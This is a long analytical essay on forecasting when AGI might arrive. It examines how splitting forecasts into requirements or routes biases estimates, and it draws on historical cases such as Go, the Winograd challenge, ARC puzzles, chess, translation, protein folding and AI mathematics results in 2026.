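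Nobody seems to have thoroughly tested whether multiplying a list of conditional probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a search for such tests that found mostly work on other methods, such as splitting a sales trend into its seasonal and long-term parts. It quotes a 2006 review that found few researchers had compared split forecasts with a control group. According to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when people tire of making so many judgments.

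The post proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, with random assignment determining whether they split it into parts. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. This would at least test splitting on questions that resolve soon, but success there would not show that it works on questions about basic research.

### Requirements and routes

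People's probabilities also depend on how someone describes the event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with a theory in which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is:

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s is the support for a description, or how strong the evidence for it seems. Naming the ways something could happen usually increases its support, because people remember possibilities they had forgotten and take the others more seriously. For instance, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes," although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

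One explanation is that people take the longer description as a hint. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's phone number. Participants had no reason to take this number as a hint, yet the average answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Physicians made the same kind of error when they judged what would happen to a hypothetical emergency patient.

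These experiments used lists of alternatives, any one of which would be enough to produce the outcome. A list of requirements for AGI is different because all of them must be met. But missing any one is enough to keep AGI from arriving on time, so the list also describes ways to fail. Support theory predicts that naming those ways will make failure seem more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone assigns a support of 10 each to "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040", and so judges the probability of AGI by 2040 to be 50%. If reading a list of missing abilities raises their support for "no AGI by 2040" to 15, the probability drops to 40%. If they instead read a list of possible routes to AGI, and this raises their support for "AGI by 2040" to 15, the probability rises to 60%. These shifts can happen even if the lists contain nothing new to the reader. Reading both would bring the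 probability back to 50%, which is a reason to include a list of routes with any list of requirements.

The effect does not always occur. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people thought death from disease was *less* likely when the description named pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before "any other disease." They attributed this to the examples narrowing people's attention to diseases that seemed unlikely causes of death. Similarly, someone who argues for short timelines by listing several far-fetched routes to AGI may make readers more skeptical.

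These results show that people are inconsistent, but not which description gives the better answer. A person who gives 40% after one list and 60% after another could be wrong both times.

### Durations

Research on how long people expect tasks to take is closer to the problem of AI timelines. People tend to underestimate the time, even for familiar work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. In 2004, Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. Moher writes in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, a University of Waterloo thesis, that Kruger and Evans also found a smaller planning fallacy.

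*Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) showed that the effect depends on which parts are listed. In one experiment, 152 students estimated how long it would take to format the same dictionary entry to match a printed version. Students who received no list of parts estimated 8.5 minutes on average. The average was 12.7 minutes when the question mentioned adding special phonetic characters, which is fiddly, and 6.2 minutes when it mentioned adding italics and boldface. In another experiment, about getting ready for a date, naming obvious parts such as taking a shower made no significant difference.

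This matters for lists like Bouchard's because their items are chosen for being hard. They leave out requirements for AGI that computers already meet, such as translation and spelling. Such a list is useful for planning research, but as a description of the distance to AGI it resembles the question that mentioned only the phonetic characters.

Thinking through a task in detail can also shorten estimates. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes another experiment on Christmas shopping, in which some students planned exactly when, where and how they would do it. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. A detailed plan may lead people to imagine everything going well, whereas a list of people to buy for reminds them how much there is to do. A roadmap to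 AGI could have the same effect as the detailed plan, particularly if the people who wrote it also intend to carry it out.

Carney (2023) offers another possible explanation in a conference poster. In his experiments, listing parts lengthened estimates only when people saw the uncertainty as due to chance rather than missing knowledge. AGI forecasters face both kinds of uncertainty, because making a discovery may depend on luck and nobody knows whether current methods need one. The poster does not show whether the effect makes estimates more accurate.

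Other researchers have had people estimate each part separately and add up the answers. Forsyth and Burt (2008) tried this with office work such as making phone calls and proofreading. In one experiment, people overestimated the time they needed by 2 to 5% when they judged several tasks together, and by 9 to 10% when they judged them one at a time. In the other, people underestimated by 13 to 26% when they judged the tasks together, and by 0 to 8% when they judged them separately. Splitting lengthened the estimates in both experiments, but made them more accurate only in the one where people had been too optimistic.

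People also give longer estimates of past time when they estimate it in parts. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then asked how long each had taken. The estimates added up to roughly 19% more than the actual time. When the same people estimated the whole session immediately afterward, their answers were roughly 15% too low. People who heard the news report first also gave longer estimates for most of what followed, apparently because they overestimated the report and then used that estimate as a starting point, or anchor, for the others. A forecaster who begins with the hardest item on a list of requirements may likewise overestimate the items that follow.

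Adding up durations can also make timelines too short. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that people can safely add only average durations, not the most likely ones. Adding medians also gives the wrong total. In the earlier example of ten capabilities developed one after another, the medians add up to 200 years, but the median for the whole sequence is about 280.

Lengthening an estimate improves it only if the original was too short. People who have done a lot of shopping, proofreading or formatting have a track record, which usually shows that they underestimate how long these tasks take. AGI has no such record because nobody has built it. Longer timelines would have improved the forecasts of AI's founders in the 1950s, but not Cotra's January 2026 forecast of software abilities, which soon looked much too conservative.

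### Tasks and occupations

The closest thing to a test of splitting in AI forecasting is a set of surveys that asked researchers about nearly the same achievement in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

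*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of these surveys, with 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest, with 2,778, and compares it with the 2022 survey. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
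| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

This order is strange because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation of labor should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The gap is also large compared with the effect of news about AI. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved by 13 years, while asking about occupations instead of tasks in 2023 moved the date by more than five times as much.

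One possible reason is that the second group had to think about particular jobs. Before the 2023 question about all occupations, the 774 respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This resembles Kruger and Evans's shopping list, except that it steers people toward the hardest item. The date for that last job could also have anchored their answers about all occupations.

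Even if this explanation is right, it is unclear which group gave the better answer. When the question is about all jobs, it makes sense to think of the last job to be automated, since a single remaining job prevents full automation. People asked about tasks may have forgotten about surgery. But those asked about jobs may have pictured a robot surgeon so vividly that they overlooked how much a general advance in AI would help with every job at once.

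Respondents may also have understood a task as something much smaller than a job. A machine could perhaps outperform a surgeon at making an incision, reading a scan and talking to a patient's family before it could run an operation from start to finish. Both dates could then be reasonable, although about 70 years is a long time to get from doing the separate tasks to doing the whole job. Or respondents may have thought about hospitals, unions and laws when they read the word "occupation", even though they were asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

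The surveys can't separate these explanations because the two groups differed both in the question they answered and in what came before it. A cleaner experiment would ask some people about every task after they considered the four jobs, and others about every occupation without that introduction. If the introduction produced most of the gap, that would be good evidence that listing particular obstacles lengthens AI timelines.

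Changing the definition doesn't always change the date much. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which respondents forecast when machines would beat the median worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is an easier target than beating workers at every task, but the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same year as in the 2016 survey. Respondents may have been dating a general idea of human-level AI rather than the exact definition.

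The LEAP panel's more recent forecast is also evidence against the idea that mentioning occupations always pushes the date into the next century. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050, close to the 2023 survey's 2047 for tasks. The comparison is rough, because LEAP's definition is easier to meet and leaves out physical jobs such as surgery and truck driving. The 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

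## Obstacles that fell suddenly

Researchers have sometimes worked on an AI problem for decades with little success and then solved it within a year or two. This happened with the board game Go, with a test of common sense in language, with a set of abstract puzzles, and in 2026 with many open problems in mathematics. Each time, people had argued that machines lacked some deep ability, much as Bouchard does about her six problems.

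### Go

Strong Go players judge a position using concepts that are much harder to turn into an algorithm than the game's rules are, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a *New York Times* forecast, made after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, that Go might take a hundred years.

Handicap stones give a rough measure of progress in Go. The weaker player puts them on the board before the game, so a program that needs fewer to beat a professional is stronger. *Computer Go*, an archived history of the field, records a program beating a professional with seven stones in 2010, and programs doing so with four in 2012 and 2013. Most of the improvement came from Monte Carlo methods, in which a program plays out many random games from a position and favors the moves that tend to win. Rémi Coulom's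 Crazy Stone was the first program to use them successfully.

In 2014, Coulom guessed that a program might win at Go without a handicap in ten years, though he added that he didn't like to make predictions. That July, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, go* that Go was still too hard for the best programs because it had so many possible moves.

DeepMind then combined search with deep neural networks, which learn from examples how to judge a position. Scientific American reported that its program, AlphaGo, won all but one of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. No program had beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions before. Five months later AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, whom *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (Taylor, 2016) calls the best player in the world.

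The experts' forecasts were worse than a simple trend line. The programs' handicap fell from seven stones to four in three years, and extending that rate of one stone a year would have predicted an even match in 2017. The trend line's accuracy may be partly luck, since the games involved different professionals and the handicap did not shrink at all between 2012 and 2013. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, also did well. In 2007 he forecast about ten years, much as Coulom did in 2014, and AlphaGo beat Lee nine years after Hsu's forecast and two years after Coulom's.

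The most important development for computer Go came from outside the field, where neural networks had recently made great progress in recognizing images. Someone who estimated the pace of computer Go from computer Go alone would have missed it. Hanson's survey has the same weakness, because he asked each specialist about progress in their own subfield.

AlphaGo left many problems unsolved. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice millions of times and always find out whether it won. Few jobs are like this. Nine years after the match with Lee, Hassabis still thought AI couldn't invent a game as good as Go.

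### Common sense in language

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small," "it" means the suitcase. The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2010 and called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A shortcut such as choosing the nearest noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. People score about 95%.

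In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain that in 2011 it seemed reasonable to think a program would need common sense to do well on the challenge. To solve the trophy example, it would have to know that something too large won't go into a container. Other examples depend on how people behave when they are hurt or ungrateful. The table combines their timeline with a 2018 result from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

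| Date | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar problems, in a public competition | 58% |
| 2018 | The original 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 | 90.1% |

Most of the six entries in 2016 relied on knowledge that programmers had written by hand, which covered only what the published examples required. The systems that succeeded in 2019 started from language models, which had learned to predict words in huge amounts of text. Researchers then trained these models further on sentences like those in the test.

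Several people had warned that the challenge could be solved without any real understanding. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, predicting that it would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did nothing for the general problem. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan built the first system that did much better than chance while he was a graduate student.

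Kocijan and Davis conclude that the skeptics were right, and that a program can solve these sentences without common sense. They cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the high scores on lax marking, clues in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't choose the right explanation for it.

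One known flaw is too small to explain the 90.1% score. In 37 of the 273 sentences, word associations are enough to reveal the answer. For example, people often talk about repairing a roof but rarely about repairing a tree. The system got about 246 sentences right, so even if it got all 37 of these, it must also have solved about 209 of the other 236, or 89%. Leaked answers are harder to rule out, because Davis's sentences had been online for years.

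Many problems remained in 2022. Language models often produced nonsense, video systems understood little of what was happening in a video, and robots barely understood their surroundings. AI systems had therefore passed the test well before they had the common sense it was meant to measure. Still, the 2019 scores turned out to be good evidence that language models were worth watching, because the same method led to the chatbots that later earned full marks for reading and writing from Hendrycks and his colleagues.

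### Abstract puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system could work out a rule it had never seen before. Memorizing more text should not help much with this, and for about five years language models did badly even as they became far larger. As late as March 2026, the newest models still did badly if they had to answer without reasoning first.

Developers overcame this obstacle by training models to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced o3's breakthrough score on December 20, 2024. Skeptics were right that bigger models would not be enough for these puzzles, but it was a mistake to infer that the missing idea was decades away.

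ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, three months later. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best model had scored 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on the harder ones.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, but scores then rose very fast.

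| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 17 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of the September jump came from how ARC Prize ran the test. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second setup adds OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. Forrester's 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra came from the standard setup, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% with the second. The lower score is still twice the July record, but better memory management apparently accounted for much of the difference between the two scores.

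ARC Prize had expected that even a system that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. It tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra's results matter for Bouchard's point about data efficiency, which is based on AlphaStar. Astra needed less experience of a new game than a typical person did. This comparison excludes both what Astra had learned in training and what people had learned before they played.

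Success on one ARC test does not guarantee success on the next. In November 2026, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on the original puzzles and only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that Astra's result does not amount to AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

### Mathematics in 2026

In October 2025, AISI listed a lack of original insight among the limitations of AI. Mathematical research was an obvious place to look for such insight. Models had recently won gold medals at the mathematical olympiad for high school students, but open problems were harder, and even the easier ones were being solved slowly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed status from open to solved over 20 months in 2024 and 2025. Some of those had been solved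 years before, but nobody had updated the list.

Few people expected AI to solve a major mathematical conjecture so soon. In December 2025, the prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that this would happen before 2027, and the earliest deadline with at least even odds was 2030. The market is small and uses play money, so its prices are only a rough guide to opinion.

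In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials open since 1939 (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Around the end of that month OpenAI announced ten more results, all on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. On October 6 it released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases.

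The most striking result concerned the Riemann hypothesis (RH), a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function have real part 1/2. Nobody had proved that the real parts stay below any fixed number less than 1 until OpenAI's model proved that none is above 7/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH," and Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), said he had thought of it as "complete science fiction." About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

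djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. The method was to rank open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, take the top 100, and count how many had been resolved. The answer was 32 in six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four. At the older pace of less than one a year, a forecaster would have expected none or perhaps one.

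Counting mentions measures a problem's fame rather than its difficulty. A problem may come up often because it is easy to state or because other results depend on it. The count also treats proofs and counterexamples alike, and a counterexample can sometimes be found by searching. But counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The wave also includes problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI, so it doesn't measure what AI can do alone.

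Mathematicians disagree about how original the work is. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favorite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and called them "deeply creative." The paper on the Riemann zeros describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. If this is still recycling, which was AISI's complaint about AI research in 2025, then recycling can solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and it is less clear that AGI needs anything more.

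Sixty-eight of the top 100 problems are still open. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas. Models also remained weaker at work that requires judgment, where no proof checker can verify their answers.

### Why slow progress can end abruptly

Sometimes one method improves many abilities at once. The language models that did well on Winograd's sentences were not designed specifically to resolve pronouns. Similarly, reasoning helped with both puzzles and mathematics. OpenAI's ten results on long-stuck problems came from an early version of Astra, which later mastered ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster in 2025 could easily have listed mathematical insight and learning unfamiliar games as separate requirements and missed their shared cause.

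A surge in investment can have a similar effect. At a Go tournament in 2014, a reporter found Coulom "hunched over a battered Macbook laptop" (quoted in American Go E-Journal, 2014). Google bought DeepMind that year, and a team of 20 worked on AlphaGo. Coulom's forecast of ten years might have been sensible for a field made up of small teams.

In mathematics, the extra effort came from computers. OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000, although the result on the Riemann zeros was an exception. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems at once, while a human mathematician might seriously attempt a few dozen in a career.

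A score can also stay flat while the skills behind it improve. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). At 99% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Chance of finishing all ten steps |
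|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% |

The error rate fell steadily, so someone tracking it could have predicted the jump in the last column, where the system appears to go from useless to good in four years. Kocijan and colleagues note that other researchers have described the sudden rise in Winograd scores as an "emergent capability." ARC-AGI-3 may be a better example of the arithmetic, because a player needs to explore, model, set goals and plan. If each of these works 30% of the time, all four work together less than 1% of the time, but if each works 99% of the time, all four work together 96% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they resemble the scores before and after the summer of 2026.

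The example assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never recovers from one. If the year 2 system noticed and fixed half its mistakes, it would do as well as the table's system does in year 3. Longer tasks are also much harder. At 99% success per step, a system completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, so an obstacle that seems to have fallen can reappear when people try longer tasks.

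Forecasters can sometimes test the parts separately, as they could with the error rate above, to find out whether a score near zero hides this kind of progress. For continual learning, they would need tests that give credit for partial success.

Finally, the test may have been easier than the ability it stood for. Winograd's sentences are the clearest case, but Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* gives others. People once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking to play chess. Five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said that a top score on an advanced high school biology exam required a lot of reasoning, but GPT-4 seemed to manage it mainly with a vast store of knowledge. When an obstacle falls this way, we learn that it was a poor choice of requirement, but we learn little else about AGI.

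An obstacle can fall suddenly for more than one reason. A general method and a large influx of money both contributed to AlphaGo, and the Winograd scores rose partly because language models improved and partly because the test had flaws. A method that improves several required abilities should shorten a timeline, and so should new investment that is likely to continue, but a flawed test should not.

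### How often obstacles fall

People remember Go and the Winograd sentences because those obstacles fell. These cases show that slow progress can end quickly, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often it does. The same three success stories could come from a set of six obstacles, of which 50% fell within two years, or a set of 600, of which 0.5% did.

OpenAI's results in mathematics show why it matters how many problems were tried. When the company announced its ten advances, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. For the October release, it reported trying about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to 9% of those tried, and the full solutions to 6%. An earlier announcement had reported a rate of 45%. Nobody could have told from the successful proofs alone which rate was right.

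Self-driving was an obstacle that did not fall on schedule. Teams did well in a contest for driverless cars in 2007, and billions of dollars of investment followed. About 16 years after the contest, Second Thoughts found that the cars were still not ready for general use, even though they had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. Every solved problem revealed new ones. Pranksters disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and one car drove into a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. Progress was slow even though a general method and a lot of money were available.

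Lists of unsolved problems have the opposite bias. Bouchard wrote hers in November 2025, so it could only include problems that were still unsolved then. It could not include Go or the Winograd sentences, which had once looked hopeless but had since been solved. Every item on such a list has a long record of failure because solved problems are left out. A reader who sees six problems that have gone unsolved for decades may conclude that such problems are hardly ever solved, but the list was bound to give that impression because of how it was selected.

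A fair estimate of how often problems are solved suddenly needs a list chosen without regard to which ones were solved. The count of the 100 most-discussed problems comes close, since djbinder ranked them by mentions and reported the failures along with the successes. About a third were solved in six months, but these were mathematics problems, where a computer can often check an answer and a model can try again at once. Forecasters have no good reason to expect the same rate for robotics or for learning on the job, where it can take months to find out whether something has worked.

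## Obstacles that were bypassed

A bypass reaches a goal while the supposed bottleneck remains unsolved. Driverless-taxi companies use one when remote staff help a stuck car. AlphaGo instead solved the bottleneck itself by becoming good at judging positions, which earlier Go programs had done badly.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a required step has probability *p* of succeeding, and an independent alternative route has probability *q*. The alternative matters only if the step fails, so the chance of getting past that point is:

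*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

If both probabilities are 50%, the result is 75%. The table applies the formula to a project with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance.

| Alternatives available | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| A 50% alternative to one of the steps | 4.7% |
| A 50% alternative to every step | 23.7% |
| One route that skips all five steps, with a 20% chance | 22.5% |

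An alternative to one step hardly raises the overall chance of success while the other four steps each still have only a 50% chance. A single unlikely approach that avoids the whole list raises it almost as much as a good alternative at every step, but a forecaster who goes through the list item by item can easily overlook such an approach.

The formula assumes that whatever blocks a step doesn't affect its alternative. If each alternative works only 20% of the time once its step has failed, the 23.7% drops to about 8%. It is also hard to estimate the chance of finding a route that nobody has invented yet, and the famous successes below, like Go and the Winograd sentences, can't show how often people find one.

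### Chess

In the 1950s, many researchers expected that a machine would have to think about chess somewhat as strong human players do, considering a few promising moves and ignoring the rest. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 why this selectiveness seemed necessary. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 possibilities, and three moves by each side lead to a billion. A machine that checked one position every microsecond would need almost 17 minutes to look that far ahead. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor."

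Chess programs won by searching faster rather than by picking out good moves. In 1973 the programmers of the leading American program, at Northwestern University, gave up on selecting moves and had it examine every move to a fixed depth, which worked better. Programs could also use alpha-beta pruning, which skips a move once the program has found a reply that refutes it. Pruning doesn't change which move the program chooses at a given depth. At best, it cuts the number of positions examined to about its square root, so the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time.

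By 1997 Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, enough to cover Shannon's billion in five seconds, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Speed wasn't the only reason it won, since grandmasters had helped tune its rules for judging positions, and it searched some critical lines much more deeply than others. But Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and electrical engineer, had spent decades on a program meant to reason like a master, and it never became a strong player.

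In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and do much more than play chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. Someone who said in 1990 that machines couldn't plan in general was right, and would still have been right after Kasparov lost, but it was a mistake to infer that machines couldn't win at chess without that ability.

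The opposite mistake would have been to cross planning off the list of requirements for AGI in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Hassabis still had long-term planning on his list in 2026. Fast search and AlphaGo's practice games both need exact rules and a clear winner, which a manager reorganizing a hospital doesn't have. AGI has to handle both kinds of task, so bypassing an obstacle for one task may not remove it as an obstacle to AGI.

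A substitute can also fail at parts of the task it was built for. DeepMind's later programs mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes how people found Go positions that could defeat a similar program but that a relative newcomer would have handled. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London tested game-playing agents on Nim, a children's matchstick game for which mathematicians know the best move in every position. Even heavily trained agents missed winning moves, and on larger boards their predictions were close to guesses. High average scores can hide such failures, which matter more in work where a single mistake can do serious harm.

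### Translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, was one of the first people to work on machine translation full time. By 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A human translator knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine could work this out only if it had an encyclopedia of facts about the world, and he called giving it one "utterly chimerical." He recommended machines that would help human translators instead.

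For some purposes, people avoided the problem by settling for narrower or less accurate translation. From 1977, a Canadian system called Météo translated weather forecasts from English into French, a job in which ambiguities like the two meanings of "pen" don't arise. Around 1990, researchers at IBM took a more general approach. They had a computer calculate which words and phrases tended to correspond in the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Systems of this type didn't need a hand-written encyclopedia, and although they made many mistakes, they were good enough for a reader who wanted the gist of a foreign web page.

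Today's language models translate far better, and they can usually explain why the box must be in a playpen. The example is famous, so they may have read the explanation, but they also handle many sentences that nobody has written about. Some people think the models bypassed world knowledge by learning extremely detailed patterns of words. Others think they acquired that knowledge from text, which would mean Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs it and wrong only about how hard it would be to provide. In 2021, Elazar found that models often chose the right noun in Winograd sentences but the wrong explanation, which favored the first view. Models now give much better explanations, which favors the second.

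Whether the models acquired general knowledge of the world or learned a trick that works for translation matters a lot to a forecast about AGI, though not to one about translation alone. General knowledge should also help them with medicine, law and household robots. If they learned a trick, those tasks are about as far away as before, as general planning was after Deep Blue. A forecaster can check whether the same models also improved at tasks that need the knowledge but have little to do with translation. Language models did, which is a good reason to think that at least part of the obstacle is gone.

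### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the chain cheaply, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. One way to predict the shape is to simulate the forces between the atoms as the chain folds. The simulation typically advances about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps, and many proteins need more than a millisecond to fold.

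DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shape without simulating the folding. It learned from about 170,000 structures biologists had already worked out, and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. If two amino acids tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Until 2016, the best teams typically scored about 40 out of 100 or less in the hardest category of a contest that biologists hold every two years. An earlier AlphaFold scored just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

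Someone who tracked only the speed of folding simulations would have missed this. The contest scores gave two years' warning because they measured results regardless of method. A forecaster who worries about a bottleneck can also get early warning by tracking tests of both the final task and the missing ability.

AlphaFold 2 didn't solve every problem that a good simulation would. It doesn't show how a protein reaches its final shape, and it does less well with proteins that switch between several shapes. It also depended on half a century of laboratory work on known structures. There is no comparable archive for many of the jobs that AGI would have to do.

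### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Bypassing continual learning would matter more than bypassing any other item on recent lists. Khoja and Hiscott thought it was the only one of GPT-5's weaknesses that needed a breakthrough. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued for treating it as a bottleneck in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and his main complaint was that they never got better. A model might pick up his taste after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost this at the end of the session, so he kept hiring people, who improve with practice.

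Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each one plays once, makes a mistake and goes home, leaving written notes for the next, who has never touched the instrument. He thinks no notes could enable the last student to play well on the first attempt. He expected current models to take over less than a quarter of white-collar employment if AI progress stopped altogether. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

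Patel's timeline is much shorter than Bouchard's, although both stress that current models lack continual learning. Patel saw no obvious way to add this ability, but he pointed out that the first GPT model had appeared only seven years earlier.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also pointed out that AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that most of this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills for themselves. He also described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently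 and a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, too many to build a separate training program for each.

The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. Even if a model could learn Excel on the job, a company might pay to teach it once so that customers don't each have to wait while it learns. Patel accepts this for common tools, and his argument depends on how much of a typical job is specific to one workplace.

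The saxophone comparison also makes notes look less useful than they are. The students have never played, whereas a language model starts a new job with a lot of relevant training. A professional saxophonist could learn a lot from a page of notes on how a new bandleader likes a piece played. Notes should work well for facts and preferences people can put into words, and badly for skills they can't. A definition of AGI that leaves out physical work excludes many of those skills, but probably not an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy.

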